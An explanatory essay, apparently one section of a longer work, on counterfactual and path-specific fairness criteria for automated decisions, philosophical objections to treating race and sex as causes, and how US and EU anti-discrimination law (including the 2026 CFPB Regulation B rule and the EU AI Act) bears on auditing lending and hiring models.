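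In another of their cases, a hospital allocates two doses of a scarce drug to maximize patients' total health gain. Alice and Bob get one dose each, which leaves them equally healthy. The hospital's rule fails the criterion if medical condition is on the list of protected attributes, because Bob would have received both doses if he had stood to gain enough. A luck egalitarian who objects only to unequal results would not object. The criterion seems the better guide here for an auditor, who has to assess the rule and not just its result for two patients.

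The philosophers conclude that no fairness measure suits every context, and that people should decide which principle applies before choosing a measure. In the Spanish case, though, the more specific trouble is that counterfactual fairness treats every effect of ethnicity as suspect, including its effect on a skill that the job requires.

### Allowing some effects of the protected attribute

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a version of counterfactual fairness that allows the protected attribute A to affect the decision in some ways. Someone first sorts the causal paths from A to the decision into fair and unfair ones. A decision is fair to a person if changing A along only the unfair paths would not have changed it. If the path from ethnicity through fluency in Spanish counts as fair, the internship exam meets this criterion.

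The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants, according to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025). Bickel and colleagues investigated in 1975 and found no significant difference between men's and women's admission rates within departments. Women had applied in larger proportions to the departments that were hardest to get into.

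Suppose a university has two departments, one that admits 60% of its applicants and one that admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 80% of men but only 40% of women apply to the first, the university admits 52% of men and 36% of women. Its admissions process fails the original form of counterfactual fairness, because some of the women it rejected would have applied to the less competitive department if they had been men. A path-specific test that treats the effect of sex on department choice as acceptable changes each woman's sex but keeps her department the same, so it finds no difference in her chance of admission.

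Chiappa and Gillam state that the effect through department choice is not unfair. Kusner and colleagues reach the same judgement in the supplement to their 2017 paper, arguing that applicants control which course they apply for. That argument covers only the first half of the path from sex to department to admission. Applicants may choose their departments freely, but they do not decide how many places each department has. A critic could accept the women's choices and still ask why the university offered so few places in the subjects they wanted.

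### What the Berkeley figures can show

Even if department choice is a fair path, comparing men and women within each department may not isolate the direct effect of sex. The statistician William Kruskal pointed out to Bickel that a hidden cause, such as an applicant's state of residence, might influence both the choice of department and the decision. A department could then discriminate and still admit men and women at equal rates. For example, if the women who applied were better qualified than the men, fair treatment would have produced a higher admission rate for women.

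Bhadane and colleagues worked out what can be learned from the data when such causes may exist. Their test adds two numbers for each department. The first is the share of the university's male applicants, or of its female applicants, whichever is larger, who applied to that department and got in. The second is the share who applied there and did not get in, again using the larger of the two sexes' shares. If the total exceeds 1 for any department, sex must have affected decisions directly, assuming that no hidden factor influences both sex and department choice or both sex and admission.

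The six largest departments passed easily, but Bhadane and colleagues say these data cannot settle whether Berkeley was fair. The test can miss even blatant discrimination. Suppose that 30% of men and 30% of women apply to a department that admits every man and rejects every woman. The total is only 0.6, so the department passes, because the men who applied might all have been strong applicants and the women all weak ones.

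Auditing an automated system is easier than studying the decisions of a 1973 committee, because sex cannot directly affect the output if it is not an input. If sex is an input, the auditor should test each department separately, because a bias towards men in one department can cancel a bias towards women in another in an average over all departments.

### Two ends of one scale

The path-specific definition connects the two criteria. Kusner and colleagues' version holds some inputs at their actual values, because A's influence on them is acceptable, and lets the others change. Write l for a person's values on the acceptable inputs and r for their values on the rest. A system f that always gives the same output for the same record passes if

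f(l, r, a) = f(l, r′, a′),

where r′ is what the remaining inputs would have been if the person had belonged to group a′ and l had stayed the same.

If no input is acceptable, everything that A influences changes with it, and the condition is counterfactual fairness. If every input is acceptable, only A changes, and the condition becomes f(x, a) = f(x, a′), where x is all of the person's other inputs. An attribute-flip test checks this second condition, and every unaware system passes.

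Suppose a university scores its applicants. Women tend to apply to more competitive departments, which lowers their scores by 10 points. Their referees also underrate them, which lowers their scores by another 4. The university may add a bonus for women. The table shows how much higher or lower a woman's score is than it would have been if she were a man, counting only the causal paths that the auditor does not accept.

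| Bonus for women | Accept no path | Accept the path through department | Accept the paths through department and references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | −10 | 0 | 4 |
| 14 | 0 | 10 | 14 |

Each policy passes one standard and fails the other two. The university satisfies unawareness with no bonus and counterfactual fairness with a bonus of 14. Someone who holds applicants responsible for their choice of department but not for biased references would want a bonus of 4. Someone else could hold the reverse view, so with more inputs the standards between unawareness and counterfactual fairness no longer fall in a single order.

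Sorting whole inputs into fair and unfair can be too crude, because one input may carry both kinds of effect. Suppose applicants with better references apply to more competitive departments. The competitiveness rating of an applicant's department equals half their reference score, plus 6 if they are a woman, plus an individual error. A woman with a reference score of 60 applies to a department rated 40. Chiappa and Gillam's method would correct her record as follows.

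1. Infer her individual error, which is 40 − 30 − 6 = 4.
2. Remove the referees' bias by raising her reference score from 60 to 64.
3. Recalculate the department from the corrected reference: 32 + 6 + 4 = 42.

The system then predicts from 64 and 42, treating her as a man wherever sex would affect the score directly. This keeps the 6 points that reflect her own preference and any information in the reference about her ability. Chiappa and Gillam designed the method partly to keep this information, which earlier approaches discarded. The method still requires equations, so it has the same uncertainties as a counterfactual audit.

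At the unawareness end of the scale, *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization* (2020) requires only that a model not learn the direct effect of the protected attribute, as long as the other inputs are fair. In a financial application, it would typically count income as fair, but not the race of the applicant's mother. So even this standard requires someone to decide which inputs are fair.

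When the two criteria conflict, the underlying disagreement is about that decision. If race affects income and income affects repayment, one person may regard income as a legitimate measure of what a borrower can afford, while another may see it as the result of discrimination by employers. They could agree on every number in the causal model and still disagree about the loan. A compromise such as path-specific fairness does not avoid the drawbacks, because Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem about dominated policies also covers it.

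### Can anyone switch a person's race or sex?

All these calculations treat race or sex as one variable in a causal model and department or income as others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this misunderstands what race and sex are. They challenge modularity, the assumption that one can alter the mechanism behind one arrow in a causal graph and leave the others intact. In the Berkeley graph, modularity implies that men and women could start choosing departments in the same way without changing how being a woman affects admissions committees.

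Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish causes from constituents. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the throw comes first, whereas two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than causing it. Social categories can have constituents too. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass, for example, are part of what Catholicism is. If every Catholic went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, a modular graph would still show the same religion with the same effects, which is absurd. In the same way, they argue, people's treatment of mathematics as a subject for men is part of what sex means in our society, so "woman" would mean something different in a world without that pattern.

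They also argue that sex discrimination matters because sex already shapes people's education, careers and standing. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational and unkind, but this is not the kind of wrong people object to in sex discrimination. A test that subtracts the "indirect effects" of sex on education, careers and standing to isolate a pure effect therefore removes the reason for measuring the effect of sex.

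The earlobe example explains well why societies protect some traits and not others, but it is less convincing as an objection to measurement. Once a society protects a trait, people can reasonably ask how much a particular decision depends on it, even if that dependence is not why the trait is protected.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a related problem. The claim that a bank would have given Nora a mortgage if she had not been Latina can be read in more than one way. In one version, she has the same job and address but different ancestors. In another, she grew up in a different neighbourhood and went to different schools. The bank might reject her in one version and accept her in the other, and no fact about the world determines which version is the right comparison. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that anyone who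 uses such counterfactuals should state the choices and value judgements behind them.

They also wrongly describe the 2017 definition as holding everything about a person constant except their race, which is what an attribute-flip test does.

### The replies

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of the objection, and they consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. In their view, "changing someone's race" is shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Swapping a name is one such change. They also argue that nobody could say the unfairness was real without believable causal paths from race to the outcome.

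This is a good answer to the older objection that race cannot be a cause because no experimenter can assign it. It does not fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who agree that practical difficulty is not the issue. They could ask which changes belong in the collection. Living in a segregated neighbourhood belongs there if it is part of being Black in America. If it is instead an effect of being Black, it comes later in the causal model, and an auditor may have to decide whether the path through neighbourhood is fair.

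*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) offers a way to make this choice explicit. It treats race as a high-level variable made up of lower-level features, which the analyst must specify. Race can then cause worse treatment without being separate from those features. Two analysts who disagree about what race consists of may still reach opposite verdicts on the same system, but each can see which assumption to challenge.

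An auditor can also avoid part of the problem by asking a narrower question. For the entrance test, the auditor could ask what an applicant would have scored after attending a better school, which does not require imagining the applicant in another group. But the answer covers only schooling, so the auditor would need a separate question for every other way group membership might matter.

### Which audits the objection affects

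The objection is most serious for audits, including path-specific ones, that generate a record for the same person in another group. If department choice is part of what sex is, an auditor has no separate path through department to accept or reject.

Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) discusses an earlier article by Kohler-Hausmann that criticises the idea that name-swap experiments isolate the effect of race. If Black applicants face more obstacles in building an impressive résumé, two identical résumés under the names Greg and Jamal do not describe people who differ only in race. The essay also discusses why nobody runs the experiment with Katie and Claire. Researchers choose Greg and Jamal because of what those names mean in American society, so they already treat race as more than a label that one can swap.

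Such an experiment still shows whether employers react to names, but it is less clear what their reaction shows about race. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* separates the empirical question of what employers have in mind when they perceive an applicant's race from the question of which comparisons reveal discrimination, which requires a moral or conceptual argument.

Comparisons of outcomes between groups are much less vulnerable to objections about counterfactuals. An auditor who reports that a lender approves 60% of one group and 45% of another has to classify applicants by group, but doesn't have to say what would have happened to any of them had they belonged to the other group.

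The objection doesn't apply to unawareness as a test, since reading a list of inputs requires no counterfactual. The test's moral significance is harder to defend. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that acting on sex itself really differs from acting on its social meaning, and they reject the usual grounds for separating direct from indirect effects. If they are right, a system that relies on patterns of work and study that help to make up sex is already acting on sex, whether or not sex is an input. They do not think that every such system is wrongful, because that depends on a moral theory of how people may treat the group. The auditor can still report truthfully that sex is not an input, but to claim that the system does not act on sex, the auditor would also have to argue that none of its inputs is part of what sex is.

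## What does anti-discrimination law require an auditor to check?

American courts distinguish disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (applying a neutral rule that harms one group more without adequate justification). European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Disparate treatment resembles failing unawareness, and disparate impact somewhat resembles failing counterfactual fairness, but an auditor who relies on either resemblance will get some cases wrong.

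### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A lender that adds a surcharge for women commits explicit disparate treatment. A lender that avoids a district because most of its residents are Black also commits disparate treatment, even if its model doesn't use race, because the lender's reason for a rule matters as well as the rule's wording. So an unaware model usually avoids explicit disparate treatment, but its developer may still have chosen the inputs for an unlawful reason. A model that fails unawareness can also be lawful. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) protects applicants from age discrimination but allows lenders to use age, within limits, in a statistically sound credit score.

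The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white applicants, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The Court held that such requirements could be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

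A disparate impact claim has three steps. The claimant shows that a rule harms one group disproportionately. The defendant can reply that the rule meets a legitimate need. The claimant can still win by identifying another rule that would meet the need equally well with less disparity.

Disparate treatment uses a counterfactual test that differs from the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the usual test of causation as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. An attribute-flip test works the same way. Disparate impact compares groups, so a claimant does not have to show what would have happened to any individual had they belonged to the other group.

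The table applies both doctrines to models from earlier sections, whether or not American law covers each of those decisions.

| Model | Unaware | Counterfactually fair | Disparate treatment claim | Disparate impact claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium based on car colour: 1.5X − 1.5 | Yes | No | Weak, unless the insurer chose colour in order to charge the group more | Possible: the group pays 3 points more on average |
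| Premium based on colour and race: 3X − 6A | No | Yes | Strong | Weak: average premiums are equal |
| Cut-off of 65 for everyone, when worse schooling hides one group's greater talent | Yes | No | Weak | Weak: equal shares of each group get in |
| Premium based on driving experience, which differs between the groups but which group membership does not influence | Yes | Yes | Weak | Possible, though experience may be easy to justify |

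The premium that uses race is also more accurate than the one based on colour alone. It would therefore be an ideal less discriminatory alternative, except that using race could itself be challenged as disparate treatment.

### The ban on adjusting test scores

Congress has outlawed one way of making scores counterfactually fair. From 1981, the US Employment Service encouraged state job centres to report results from its General Aptitude Test Battery as percentiles within each applicant's racial or ethnic group. Employers therefore saw different percentiles for a Black and a white applicant with the same raw score. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended this practice, known as race norming. It bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

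An employer could make the entrance test in the earlier example counterfactually fair by adding ten points to the disadvantaged group's scores or lowering that group's cut-off. If the groups are racial, the 1991 Act forbids both, even if the evidence for the ten points is good. The Act might also forbid the percentile shortcut that Rosenblatt and Witter tried on the law school data, because it is almost the same as race norming.

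The employer can still choose a different test, but doing so after seeing the results is risky. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost no Black or Hispanic candidates had scored high enough for promotion. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. Fear of a disparate impact claim would have excused the decision only if the city had strong evidence that it would lose such a claim.

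Courts have been more flexible about sex. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14, and a man who did 29 sued. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that an employer may set different fitness standards for men and women if the standards reflect physiological differences and are equally hard for both to meet. This test comes close to counterfactual fairness for sex. Different cut-offs by race would be difficult to defend in the same way, because the court relied on physical differences between the sexes.

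### The 2026 change in US credit law

The 1991 ban covers only employment. Lenders have to follow ECOA, and people now disagree about whether it allows disparate impact claims. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, referred to Congress's intention to apply an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs* to credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over the regulation in 2011, reversed this position on 22 April 2026 in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under the rule, which took effect on 21 July, ECOA does not support disparate impact claims. Neutral criteria remain unlawful if a lender designed or applied them as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected attribute.

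The change followed an April 2025 executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it without substantive changes.

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed attributes but does not mention the effects of an action. The Supreme Court decides law by law whether disparate impact claims are possible, and has looked for wording about effects. The employment law in *Griggs* covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and the Fair Housing Act covers acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), justices who disagreed about other parts of the case agreed that a ban on age discrimination without such wording covered only disparate treatment.

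The strongest argument against the CFPB's reading of ECOA comes from section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. Section 805 forbids discrimination in much the same words as ECOA and does not mention effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB replies that section 805 also exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race and other protected attributes, an exemption that would be pointless if neutral factors could never lead to liability. It argues that ECOA's exemptions, such as the one for age, differ because they protect lenders from disparate treatment claims.

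Critics read the phrase "on the basis of" differently. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents the plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits over the rule, argues that the Supreme Court used that phrase in *Griggs* itself. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, Congress had that decision in mind when it wrote the law, and courts and agencies accepted disparate impact claims for 50 years. A 1976 Senate report did recommend *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB answers that a committee report cannot supply what the statute leaves out. It adds that only two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows such claims, and that neither analysed the text.

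Other critics point out that ECOA bases the amount of punitive damages partly on how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that intentional conduct ranges in degree from recklessness to deliberate malice.

The comparison with home loans seems to be the critics' best argument. If the words of section 805 allow disparate impact claims over mortgages, there should be a good reason why similar words exclude them for car loans. But the Supreme Court said very little about the wording of section 805, so judges could decide that its conclusion applies only to housing. The Court also relied on the appraisers' exemption, but the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added this long after it first enacted section 805, so the exemption is weak evidence of what the original words meant.

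The CFPB's interpretation does not bind the courts. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide what a statute means without deferring to an agency. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. The Alliance argues that parts of the rule conflict with ECOA, and that the CFPB analysed the costs inadequately and allowed only 32 days for comments. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed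 the second in Massachusetts on 29 October. Both cases appeared to be pending in early December 2026.

The rule also bars profit-making lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special credit programme. Lenders could previously use these characteristics lawfully in such programmes, which serve groups that would otherwise probably be refused credit or offered worse terms.

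### What an auditor would have to show

Disparate impact claims remain possible under other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on disparate impact, but the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing such claims does not depend on that regulation. Some state laws recognise disparate impact for car loans, credit cards and personal loans. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes.

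Lenders are also challenging some of these protections. They argue that New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

The lender in the earlier example uses an unaware model that adds seven points of default risk for living in a certain district. Five of those points stand in for the protected attribute, which in this case is race. Under these laws, an auditor has to show different things depending on the loan.

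| Loan | Law | What the auditor would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Fair Housing Act | The model harms the group disproportionately, and either the lender cannot justify it or a less harmful model would serve as well |
| Car loan in a state that recognises disparate impact | State law | Usually something similar |
| Car loan in any other state | ECOA under the 2026 rule | The lender designed or used the district as a proxy with the intention of disadvantaging the group |

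For the mortgage, the auditor could propose a model that adds only two points for the district. That would cut the average difference between the groups from about 3.5 points to one. The lender would probably object that the new model predicts defaults less accurately, since it leaves out the ten points that race adds in the lender's data. The auditor could answer that most of the district's weight in the current model reflects race rather than the district itself.

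For a car loan in a state without disparate impact law, this arithmetic would not be enough unless a court rejected the CFPB's interpretation or accepted the figures as evidence of intent to discriminate. The auditor would need to find out why the lender uses the district. Internal messages, minutes of the meeting that approved the input, or signs that the lender applies it selectively could help. If the training software chose the weight and nobody thought about race, there may have been no intent to discriminate.

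Telling the lender about the proxy might not change this. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts apply the same standard to credit, a lender that keeps the district because it predicts defaults could know that the district is a proxy and still not be liable.

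Auditors should measure the disparity anyway. Industry groups asked the CFPB to declare that statistics alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but the CFPB declined and left the question to the courts. The rule also covers proxies intended to help a group, as well as those intended to harm it. If a lender tried to correct a disparity by adding an input mainly because it identified and favoured the disadvantaged group, other applicants could have a claim.

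### How lenders test their models

American lenders have tested for discrimination for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders do this testing. The interviews took place before the CFPB issued its final rule.

Every interviewee from a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a team responsible for compliance. To prevent disparate treatment, these teams check each input and reject protected attributes and obvious proxies. They also ask whether the remaining inputs have an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. This process amounts to an audit of fairness through unawareness, extended to obvious proxies.

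Models that carry the most risk, such as those that approve or price loans, also get a disparate impact test. One common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 45% of one group and 60% of another, the ratio is 0.75. Regulators have not said which values are acceptable, and methods vary widely. One firm compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and treats the model as low-risk if the predicted gap between groups is no wider than the past gap. The arrest model from the policing story would pass such a test because it reproduces the disparity in the records.

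If a model shows a disparity, most firms look for a less discriminatory one by removing one input at a time and retraining. Several interviewees thought this no longer worked for complex models, which could happen if the remaining inputs take over the deleted input's weight. A few firms train thousands of candidates and choose the least discriminatory among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Others accept no loss of performance. One vendor described modellers who argued that a change of 0.000001 in the AUROC was meaningful. Another asked why lenders that let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

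Many firms fear disparate treatment claims, so they keep demographic data away from the people who build the models. Some also hide the results of the disparate impact test, so the builders learn that they have to change the model but not how. One firm gives its modellers an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can run it, because someone who ran it 150 times might effectively recover the demographic data. Most firms avoid training methods that use race or sex, although Black and colleagues think the legal risk is smaller than lenders assume. Such a firm would be unlikely to approve a model like Kusner and colleagues' level 2 or level 3, which needs each applicant's race to make a prediction.

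This evidence counts against one of the CFPB's practical arguments, that disparate impact liability pushes lenders to balance their results by race. In the interviews, the more common problem was that lenders avoided demographic data even when it could have helped them reduce disparities. Their business managers could also reject a less discriminatory model as too expensive. Some firms used demographic data to choose among finished models, so the CFPB's concern has some basis. The sample is not representative, and people in these jobs have a legal reason to say they keep race out of their models.

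Lenders did most of this work because regulators inspected them, not because they feared lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, the firm would not review its models. The new rule could therefore reduce testing outside housing even if courts still allow private claims under ECOA.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

The lender's intention matters much less in the European Union. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably, because of racial or ethnic origin, than another person is or would be treated in a comparable situation. The comparison can be hypothetical, but it keeps the person's situation the same, so it resembles an attribute-flip test more than the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage,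 unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Under this directive, if an auditor of the car-loan model showed that the weight given to the district puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, the lender would have to justify that weight. The auditor would not need to prove that the lender intended to discriminate. A model that met the same aim with less harm would be evidence that the current weight was unnecessary.

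Using some proxies counts as direct discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters about six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, but at a normal height elsewhere. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin, and might otherwise be indirect discrimination. The shopkeeper who complained was not Roma, but she could still rely on the EU's Race Equality Directive because the practice affected her too.

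EU insurance law comes close to requiring unawareness of sex. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics supported the difference. Since December 2012, it has been illegal for insurers to use a customer's sex to set a premium, even to correct another input that sex distorts. The European Commission's guidance still allows genuine risk factors correlated with sex, such as the size of a car's engine.

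To detect indirect discrimination, an auditor usually needs to know people's groups. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, but not on sex or age. The AI Act of 2024 created an exception for companies that provide high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring and assessing creditworthiness. These companies may process such data only when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must restrict access to the data, may not pass it to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

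The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The equality directives already cover automated decisions, so the ban on indirect discrimination still applies during the delay. The Commission's proposal for the amendment also extended the exception for sensitive data to companies that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category. An auditor at a bank that bought its model should check whether the final text kept this extension before relying on it.

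The exception is more useful for testing a model than for running a counterfactually fair one, because a counterfactually fair model may need every new applicant's ethnicity. A company that has to delete the data after correcting the bias would struggle to provide that information.
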